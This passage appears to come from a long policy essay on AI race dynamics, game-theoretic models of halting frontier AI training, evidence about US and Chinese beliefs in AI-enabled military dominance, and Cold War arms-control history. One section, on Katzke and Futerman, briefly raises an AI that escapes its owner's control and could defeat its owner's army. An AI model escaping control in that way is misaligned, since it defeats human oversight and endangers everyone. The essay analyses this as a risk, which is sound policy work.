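The opposite mistake can be worse. A government that believes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.9 would halt in the second version if it thought its rival had a 20% chance of halting too. If the rival raced, the government would expect a payoff of 0.9 but get 0.1 on average. Persuading governments that AI is not decisive therefore helps them only if the claim is true or every government is persuaded.

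Accurate beliefs about AI are not enough for a halt either, because q depends partly on what a government thinks its rival believes. A government that correctly puts p at 0.25 needs q above 0.33 to halt. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival's leaders are convinced of AI's decisive power and will race, its q can be at most 0.3, so it will race. Two governments could both privately doubt that AI was decisive and still race because each thought the other was convinced.

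Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races may convince its rival that restraint is impossible, so predicting a race can help cause one. They leave open whether a state should race if its rival were certain to, partly because an uncontrolled race might end in human extinction, which could be worse than the rival's dominance. A government that believed this would no longer have a reason to race out of fear of its rival.

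### Why belief in dominance should also frighten the leader

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that every major state knows this. They argue that these two assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous, whereas advocates of racing usually treat a high p as enough to justify it.

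Like Aschenbrenner, they expect rivals to consider attacking the leader's data centres, perhaps hoping that a limited attack would not provoke nuclear retaliation. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals had not noticed what was at stake, but then it would have no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the buildings, electricity and people involved would make that difficult. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave the leader any time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because rivals will keep up if they can steal the model and may attack if they cannot.

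An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would require very fast progress, which makes control harder. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, so a democracy that won the race might stop being a democracy.

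Each of these dangers lowers the payoff for racing alone. Suppose a government values dominance at 4, a mutual halt at 3 and a disaster at 0, and is certain that racing alone would bring dominance if nothing went wrong. If it thinks the chance of disaster is above 25%, racing alone is worth less to it than a mutual halt. A government could therefore believe completely in AI's military power and still prefer a halt. But it would have to believe in the dangers as well, and a government that is confident about winning may also be confident about staying in control.

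Fear of the rival can outweigh even a serious risk of extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival builds it, since 10% is less than 20%. If it lowered its estimate for China to 5%, it would abstain by the same reasoning, although nothing about the technology had changed.

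Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that inspection could support a halt even if it were far from perfect. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for halting alone. With those numbers, a state should halt if it believes the chance that its rival will halt is greater than one in nine. That threshold is low almost entirely because mutual restraint is valued at 10. If it were valued at 3, the chance would have to be greater than one in two. Their conclusion is therefore strongest for governments that already see a race as a disaster, which are also the easiest to persuade.

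### Attacking to prevent an advantage

Patell and Guest warn that a rival could attack first even if dominance is technically impossible, because it would be responding to the threat it perceived. They note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is.

Their model has a leader that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and a rival that must choose whether to strike beforehand. A war would cost the rival C, and being conquered or subjugated later would cost it a larger amount, V. Let s be the chance, in the rival's view, that a leader who now seems restrained will turn aggressive once it has the advantage. The rival holds back only if

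s ≤ C/V.

If the rival would lose a fifth as much from war as from subjugation, it attacks once its suspicion exceeds 20%. The model assumes that the advantage is certain to arrive, but it can be extended to a rival that is unsure of this, a case Patell and Guest discuss only in words. If the rival gives dominance a probability p, it holds back as long as p × s ≤ C/V. Its decision depends on this estimate, not on the true probability of dominance. A rival that puts p at 0.3 and s at 0.5 sees a 15% chance of subjugation and holds back. If it raises p to 0.5, the chance becomes 25% and it attacks.

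The war could therefore be prevented if the rival came to doubt that dominance is possible or to trust the leader with it. Patell and Guest study ways to build that trust, and they think reassurance is much more feasible when the rival is already unsure whether an advantage is coming and how long it would last. But some measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new limits on its use of AI-derived weapons, for example, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

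### The commitment problem

Better information would help a rival whose fears were mistaken much more than one whose fears were correct. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how two states can fight even when neither is wrong about anything. War is destructive, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, but a state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince the other that it will keep to that settlement later.

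For example, suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting would give each side an average of 40 a year, so both would prefer an equal split. Now suppose that from next year, one of them will have a 95% chance of winning. To avoid an attack, the declining state will have to concede 76 a year (95% of the 80 left after a war) and keep 24. Over ten years, it would get an average of 400 by fighting now, but at most 316 by waiting (100 in the first year, if its rival conceded everything, and 24 in each of the next nine).

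The rising state would willingly promise the declining state 45 a year to avoid the war, but the declining state knows that the rising state could demand 76 next year. Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, and in each the problem comes from a large, rapid shift in power. A gradual shift is less dangerous because the declining side loses less by waiting.

More information can even make war more likely. In 1938 the British government was unsure how much territory would satisfy Hitler, and it made a series of concessions partly to find out. What it learned convinced it that he wanted more than it would give. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of "accommodating" Hitler if Hitler wanted to annex land in the East.

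For AI, the commitment problem depends on whether the shift in power is real. If training past the threshold would bring dominance within months, accurate information would raise p, and rivals would have little reason to trust the front-runner's promises. If the shift is imaginary, the problem disappears once both sides know that. Correcting mistaken beliefs is therefore most useful when the shift is imaginary, but it cannot replace inspection if the shift is real.

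### Promises that a dominant state would keep

A leader might try to solve the commitment problem by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. In the model from Patell and Guest, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain an aggressive state would expect from using its advantage. Damage to reputation would probably be too small a penalty, especially since a dominant state would no longer depend much on other countries' good opinion. The more strongly a rival believes in dominance, the larger the penalty it will want.

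A leading state cannot prove that it will be restrained by spending money in advance. A costly gesture can normally show good intentions because only a sincere state would pay for it. But an aggressive leading state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, since it would go on to conquer its rival, so it would pay whatever a restrained one would. Intentions can also change, because a new president may not share the old one's restraint, and power itself may change what a government wants.

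Patell and Guest suggest more speculative arrangements, such as keeping many American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The American government could keep using the chips remotely. But a state with overwhelming military power might take the chips back by force, and few governments would accept this arrangement today.

A halt prevents the shift in power, so no state has to trust a dominant rival. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state does not give up some of its future strength to reassure the declining one. States sometimes create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes for this reason, and a halt agreement is the same kind of bargain. Under such an agreement, a state no longer has to guess how its rival would use dominance, but it does have to know whether the rival has stopped training.

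### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

In some models of technology races, disaster becomes more likely when rivals learn more about each other's progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

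The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e is called enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Maximum skill μ | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows only its own skill | Both skills known to both |
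|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead gains less by cutting safety. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the greatest risks, so the main danger is that both are weak. When everything is public, the danger comes from two nearly equal teams, because a small cut in safety could decide the race. Making everything public raises the risk from 33% to 42% when enmity is high and skill varies widely, but lowers it from 56% to 42% when there is less enmity and skill varies less.

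This model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They use a parameter m, called decisiveness, for how reliably a lead produces victory. If one state's score is ahead by k, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52% at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and over 99% at m = 50. In their main example, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety, and the second effect is stronger when small leads decide the race.

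An inspection system for a halt could therefore do harm if it revealed that two rivals were nearly even and the halt then collapsed. *The IAEA Solution* adds that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Inspectors might reduce this danger by reporting whether a state has stopped training without revealing how good its existing models are.

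These models concern information about rivals' progress. A belief that AI brings dominance corresponds to higher enmity in them, because losing to a dominant rival is much worse than losing to one that is merely ahead. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous. At μ = 1 with public skills, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. Convincing governments that AI is less decisive than they think, if that is true, should therefore be safer than telling them exactly how close their rivals are.

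Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races, including two between the United States and the Soviet Union. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites. President Eisenhower had not prioritized speed until then, but the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The Soviet Union had little to show in long-range missiles, so its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own.

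By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with about 40 of their own. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965. A mistaken belief had helped start the build-up, but correcting that belief did not stop it, either because the correction came too late or because the United States by then had other reasons to want the missiles.

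## What governments say and do about AI advantage

No government publishes its estimates of how likely AI is to bring dominance or how likely its rival is to honour a halt, so outsiders have to infer them from speeches, orders, budgets, military journals and exercises.

Evidence reveals a belief only if a government that held it would behave differently from one that didn't. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% estimate that a government thinks AI will be decisive in war. If 90% of governments that think so would talk about an arms race, and 80% of those that don't would do the same, such talk should raise the estimate only to 53%. Giving up billions of dollars in exports to hold a rival back is more revealing. If 60% of believers and 15% of sceptics would do that, seeing it should raise the estimate to 80%. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning gives a rough grading of the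 evidence:

| Evidence | How well it reveals belief | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches, names and slogans | Poorly | They cost little and may aim to win votes, win money or impress a rival |
| Orders and official plans | Fairly well | Officials know that rivals will read the public ones |
| Budgets and trade restrictions | Well for priorities, less well for the reasons behind them | Governments have several motives and can rely on private money |
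| Articles by military officers | Well for what officers discuss, poorly for what leaders have decided | Writers may want funding or promotion |
| Exercises and surveys | Fairly well | Players risk nothing, and designers choose the assumptions |
| Secret assessments | Best | Outsiders may wait decades to see them |

### The Pentagon's race to adopt AI

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, published his memo that month. Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage on software design. He tells his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend.

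He describes a race to use AI, not to build more capable AI. His seven leading projects include drone swarm tactics, AI agents for planning battles, better simulations, and a scheme to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He expects AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade, but he never mentions AGI or names China. His 30-day deadline for adopting new models starts only when they are publicly released. He would presumably want them before then if he thought a lead of a few months could decide a war.

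The memo sets deadlines and requires monthly progress reports, so it is better evidence of what Pentagon leaders expect than a speech would be. It suggests that they expect an operational advantage from adopting AI faster than their enemies, but it is weak evidence that they expect a decisive advantage from training past a halt threshold.

Hegseth and his colleagues have described the United States as both ahead and behind. The memo calls for building on an existing lead, and officials promise to extend it in the Department of War's press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. But New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance* quotes Hegseth as saying that America had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial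 Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. These statements are compatible if America has better models but is slow to use them. However, officials conclude from both claims that the Pentagon should go faster, so neither claim reveals much about how they see the balance.

Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumes there is an arms race without arguing for it, and that estimates of who is winning come from companies that profit from those estimates. The second objection is too strong for public models, because Epoch AI and government institutes test them independently. It is fairer for unreleased models and for how well armed forces use AI.

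### American spending and the Manhattan Project comparison

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. But the commission has no power to spend money, so it would not have to pay for the expensive program it recommended.

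Public spending on anything like a Manhattan Project for AI has been small. The original took about 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year, and the same share today would be about $125 billion. The most direct federal payments to frontier laboratories are the Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each capped at $200 million, according to Patell and Guest. If all four companies received the full amount in a single year, the total of $800 million would still be less than 1% of that $125 billion. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 financial year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3% of a total defence request of roughly $1 trillion, and much of that was for drones and uncrewed ships. The request came before Hegseth's memo, so it doesn't reflect what he has decided since.

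Low public spending could mean that the government expects companies to pay. Hegseth plans to use the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI. Trump's Genesis Mission, which was compared to the Manhattan Project when it launched in November 2025, uses government laboratories and private partners to apply AI to scientific research. But a government that leaves the work to companies gives up the secrecy and control it had over the atomic bomb. The Pentagon also spent much of 2026 trying to remove Anthropic, one of its best suppliers, over contract terms. If the government expected the first AGI to dominate the world, it would probably have tried harder to keep Anthropic.

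The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has changed its emphasis. In August 2026, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, its vice chair Michael Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation". The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers topics including data, undersea competition and the "AI tech stack", meaning the layers of technology from chips to applications. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners worried mainly that American businesses were coming to depend on cheap Chinese models, as rural phone companies once depended on Huawei. Their first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative. These worries about markets, security and espionage would justify competing with China even if AI could never bring military dominance.

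### What "super intelligence" means in Washington

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, promises to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Taken literally, this would mean that the dominance doctrine is official policy.

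The Pentagon almost certainly didn't rename its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" because of a technical advance. President Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) explains that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one and that the office's programmes continue unchanged. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the change marks no new technical milestone. Some agencies still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In December, Trump said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

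The renaming is poor evidence of what Americans believe, but a foreign analyst might reasonably read "superintelligence" in its usual sense and misjudge those beliefs.

### Talks, chips and the American lead

Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But in September 2026 he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Nobody has explained which incidents would count. Their November understanding that humans should take part in military decisions did not change the competition either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should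 involve humans, Bessent says*).

Trade policy is better evidence, because restricting exports costs American companies money. The Commerce Department tightened its rules again that month, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, which suggests the US government thinks computing power matters a great deal. But the government still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to China. Those sales would be hard to justify if it thought a few months' lead could decide the world's future. The policy fits better with a belief that AI is very important but that commercial and diplomatic interests can sometimes outweigh keeping the lead.

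### China's plan to spread AI

China's most important public AI plan is "AI+", which the State Council, its cabinet, issued in August 2025. It sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for AI agents and AI-equipped devices. These targets are for the spread of AI through the economy, and China could meet them without AI beyond a halt threshold.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a state-led Chinese effort to build AGI, and that the story of a race served the interests of Western companies. Kyle Chan of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. He found that Chinese policy documents rarely mentioned AGI, and that Xi Jinping had not used the term at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

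Part of the dispute is about translation, because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, it could have meant human-level AI or a chatbot that does many jobs. Matthew Johnson argued in October 2025 that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. The translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) replies that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose meaning better. China and the United States each have an official term for AI that the other could mistake for a plan to build something far more powerful.

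China's behaviour in the chip market also suggests that its leaders are not in a desperate hurry. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. If Beijing expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two, it would probably want every chip it could get. But Bessent had a reason to make the restrictions look successful, and Beijing might fear that Washington would cut off supplies later. Chinese companies have also been renting large numbers of foreign chips.

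Some of those companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's destination, and the head of Zhipu describes a similar aim. These ambitions are a poor guide to Beijing's military plans, just as American companies' ambitions are a poor guide to the Pentagon's. But Chinese companies pursuing AGI could approach a halt threshold without any state order.

### How Chinese officers write about AGI

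The AI+ plan does not cover the army, and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. Military writing provides some of the missing information. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, devoted a full page to an article by Rong and Hu, who teach at the university that trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, a former major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu use the English abbreviation AGI, so their meaning is clear.

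At least two prominent Chinese military thinkers take the possibility of a decisive AI advantage seriously and fear that an adversary could use it against China. They reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They think AGI would speed up science and produce autonomous swarms that are strong in attack and hard to defend against. Since attackers would have the advantage, they argue, the best defence could be to strike first. They also urge readers to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

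But they also give reasons for doubt. They recall that many countries once expected too much of cyberweapons. They warn that people with little practical experience of AGI can easily overestimate an enemy's abilities, and that AGI's predictions could make leaders overconfident. They also doubt that people could control a much more intelligent system. A reader could take their article as an argument for racing or for a halt.

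It is also only one article, and the translator found no visible follow-up. The translator describes Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 as more practical, with articles about deploying DeepSeek's models, procurement and connecting sensors to commanders. This is decent evidence that the army's public discussion moved towards adoption, as the Pentagon's did, but weaker evidence about leaders' views, because the most sensitive discussions would not appear in a newspaper.

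Chinese officers do not necessarily distinguish between American companies and the American state. A 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities to American power as a whole. They treated the company's AlphaGo program, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, as an extension of what the state could do.

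During a halt, an officer who thought this way would probably treat an American company's secret training run as a violation by the US government, even if the government knew nothing about it. He might also overestimate the government's access to company models, since in 2026 one of those companies was suing the Pentagon. Americans make a similar inference when they treat everything a Chinese laboratory does as part of a Communist Party plan.

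### What exercises and surveys have found

The most relevant experiment is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. Its 580 players played national leaders in teams during a crisis between nuclear powers. The designers gave some teams a cyberweapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, told others that their own system was vulnerable, and compared the teams' choices.

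Fear of being vulnerable did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first, though it did encourage some to automate their weapons or let subordinates launch them. The greater danger came from confidence, because teams with a cyberweapon were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. If real leaders behave the same way, believing that they have an AI advantage could be more dangerous than believing that their rival has one. But the players knew they had the weapon because the designers told them, whereas a president would have to trust an untested claim from an intelligence agency or a company.

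A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams act as governments and AI companies, comes closer to the subject of a halt. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. International agreements often emerged, but players struggled to make them robust. These findings are the facilitators' observations, not measurements from a controlled experiment. The rules also make advanced AI powerful, so players may race because it makes sense in the game, rather than because of what they believe about the real world.

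*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND paper, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which both sides used many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The result gives more reason to fear accidents than to expect an easy victory.

There appears to be no published survey of a representative group of officials, in either country, on how likely AI-enabled dominance is or whether a rival would honour a halt. Existing surveys mostly cover other questions. For example, Paul Lushenko, an American officer and researcher, asked officers at two US war colleges in 2023 whether they trusted and supported AI-enabled weapons. An officer can distrust such a weapon and still think the enemy's version would win a war, so the answers are a poor guide to how large an advantage officers expect.

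Expert opinion is easier to find, but experts disagree so widely that officials who consult them could find support for very different views. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, and worries more about small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction. Miles Brundage expects that by 2027 AI will do most of the valuable work done on computers, and warns that a state might strike if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other has.

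### Who gains from a wrong estimate

AI laboratories can gain from exaggerating the value of a lead. The claim that China will dominate the world if it develops advanced AI first is an argument for giving them contracts, cheap electricity and light regulation. But governments that believed this might take over the laboratories or stop them selling their best models abroad. Chip companies have a more consistent reason to play down the danger, since they want to export. In July 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said there was no need to worry about China's army using American chips because the army could not rely on them.

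Military contractors profit when a service believes it is behind. The services have mixed incentives. An air force that wants drones may exaggerate the enemy's, while its pilots may belittle them. A navy that spends much of its budget on submarines has a motive to doubt that AI will make them easy to find. Research institutes have incentives too, because taking AGI seriously can attract donors who do the same. RAND's AGI programme receives gifts from several philanthropists who worry about AI, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

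Intelligence analysts tend to suffer more for missing a real threat than for raising a false alarm. Suppose an analyst expects a missed threat to do ten times as much damage to their career as a false alarm. Warning is then safer for the analyst whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 9%. A president could therefore receive repeated warnings about a secret Chinese AGI programme from analysts who all thought such a programme unlikely. The warnings would be useful if they came with probabilities, but much less useful if the president heard only that China might be close to AGI.

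Governments also adjust their claims to their audience. An official may exaggerate a rival's progress to win money from a legislature, and exaggerate their own side's strength to deter that rival. A front-runner that feared a preventive attack would instead want its AI to look useful but unthreatening. China can gain from appearing uninterested in AGI, which weakens the case for export controls, or from appearing close to the frontier, which makes the controls look futile. Its public statements are therefore hard to interpret without looking at what it builds.

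### What remains secret

Hegseth's memo has a classified annex covering special initiatives. The annex could include a programme to train advanced models or to find an enemy's launchers, and it would show what the Pentagon believes about decisive advantage much better than the public text does. The House committees also put part of their findings on Chinese AI in a classified annex. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security set up classified testing of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). American officials may therefore already have better measurements of military risk than the public has.

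Even routine information is getting scarcer. Vincent found that since the Pentagon renamed its AI office, the office's website has listed only its two top officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. Because the office promises decisive superiority while disclosing less about who runs it, a foreign government has good reason to assume the worst.

China is more secretive, and how much the absence of evidence means depends on what it might be hiding. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret military AGI programme. If such a programme had a 30% chance of leaving public traces, finding none should lower the estimate to about 15%. If it had a 90% chance of leaving them, the estimate should fall to about 2%. A programme on the scale of the largest American data centres would fit the second case, because it would show up in satellite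 images. A small team using an existing company's chips would fit the first, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding does much less to rule it out.

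## Past arms agreements and beliefs about a weapon's value

Governments have overrated weapons before, and have sometimes learned otherwise from scientists, retired generals and satellite images. If correcting such beliefs makes agreement easier, the history of arms control should show it. But only a few cases are well documented, and in each one other things were changing at the same time.

### The missile gap

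After Sputnik, Americans feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. They called this the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Photographs from the Corona spy satellites, which first sent back film in August 1960, corrected this belief. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, still well above the true number of about four.

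The evidence was unusually reliable because it came from America's own cameras. Kennedy's officials accepted it, but the build-up continued, partly because of Congress. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House advisers thought 450 of the new Minuteman missiles would be enough. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the fewest he could safely propose to Congress.

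The photographs showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but American planners needed to know how many it would have in five years. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so many missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. But by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, partly because it was responding to the American build-up.

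Nobody was close to a treaty on missile numbers in 1961, so this case cannot show whether the correction would have helped one.

### Anti-missile systems, 1967 to 1972

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system called Nike-X to protect 25 American cities. Supporters on both sides believed defences would save lives. American scientists objected that an opponent could overwhelm the interceptors by adding warheads, which were cheaper. They also argued that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis.

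According to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), four current and former presidential science advisers told Lyndon Johnson directly that they opposed the full system. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had spent much of his career on defensive systems before deciding that the offence would always win. McNamara added that the Soviet Union had spent two and a half times as much as the United States on air defence, yet 90–95% of American bombers would get through.

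The Joint Chiefs disagreed in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, doubting that Soviet missile plans depended so directly on what the United States built. Congress also wanted a defence, and according to the State Department's history of the debate, McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing one. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara explained why no defence could stop a Soviet attack and announced a smaller system against China.

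The argument at first appalled Soviet leaders. Premier Alexei Kosygin asked the British foreign secretary what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to a record of a 1967 conversation (National Security Archive, 1967). He was still shocked when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin privately rather than in front of a large audience, according to another record (National Security Archive, 1967).

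Scientists had also been making the case through the Pugwash conferences, where Americans and Soviets had met since 1957. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits two senior Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government after talks with Americans in 1964. Rani, who examined the evidence for this in Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, is more cautious. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and sympathetic by the end of the year, so the meetings probably changed scientists' minds. There is much less evidence that the scientists changed the minds of Soviet leaders, because few records are available of the advice those leaders received.

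Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet technical advisers had already concluded that the interceptors would not work. In that case, the Soviet Union would have given up little by limiting them, and its leaders wanted an arms agreement anyway. In both accounts, doubts about the weapon made the treaty easier to reach, but it is unclear whether those doubts came from American arguments or disappointing Soviet projects.

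The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, because a nationwide defence would have needed huge radars that took years to build.

### Biological weapons

Many American commanders in the 1960s saw little use for biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Supporters could point to trials suggesting that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need biological ones. He warned that developing them further could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people.

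In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. He only had to believe that they added little to the nuclear arsenal, not that they were useless. He also had political reasons, since protesters were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and giving up biological weapons was an easy concession. The decision required no trust in the Soviet Union, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

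The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their programme in secret, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe Soviet officials who assumed that the Americans were also cheating. The convention provided for no inspections that could have corrected them. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistaken belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, suggested in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme.

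Soviet leaders might have expanded the programme even if they had believed Nixon, though. Some Soviet biologists promoted the military uses of genetic research to get funding for it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly with lasers in orbit. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and use SDI to stop the rest. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) argues that they also feared "space-strike weapons", beams that could hit targets on the ground almost instantly.

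Soviet scientists were sceptical early on. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses Soviet archives to describe a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, which judged that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless wanted a programme like the American one, and in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a broad package of research into missile defence and space weapons.

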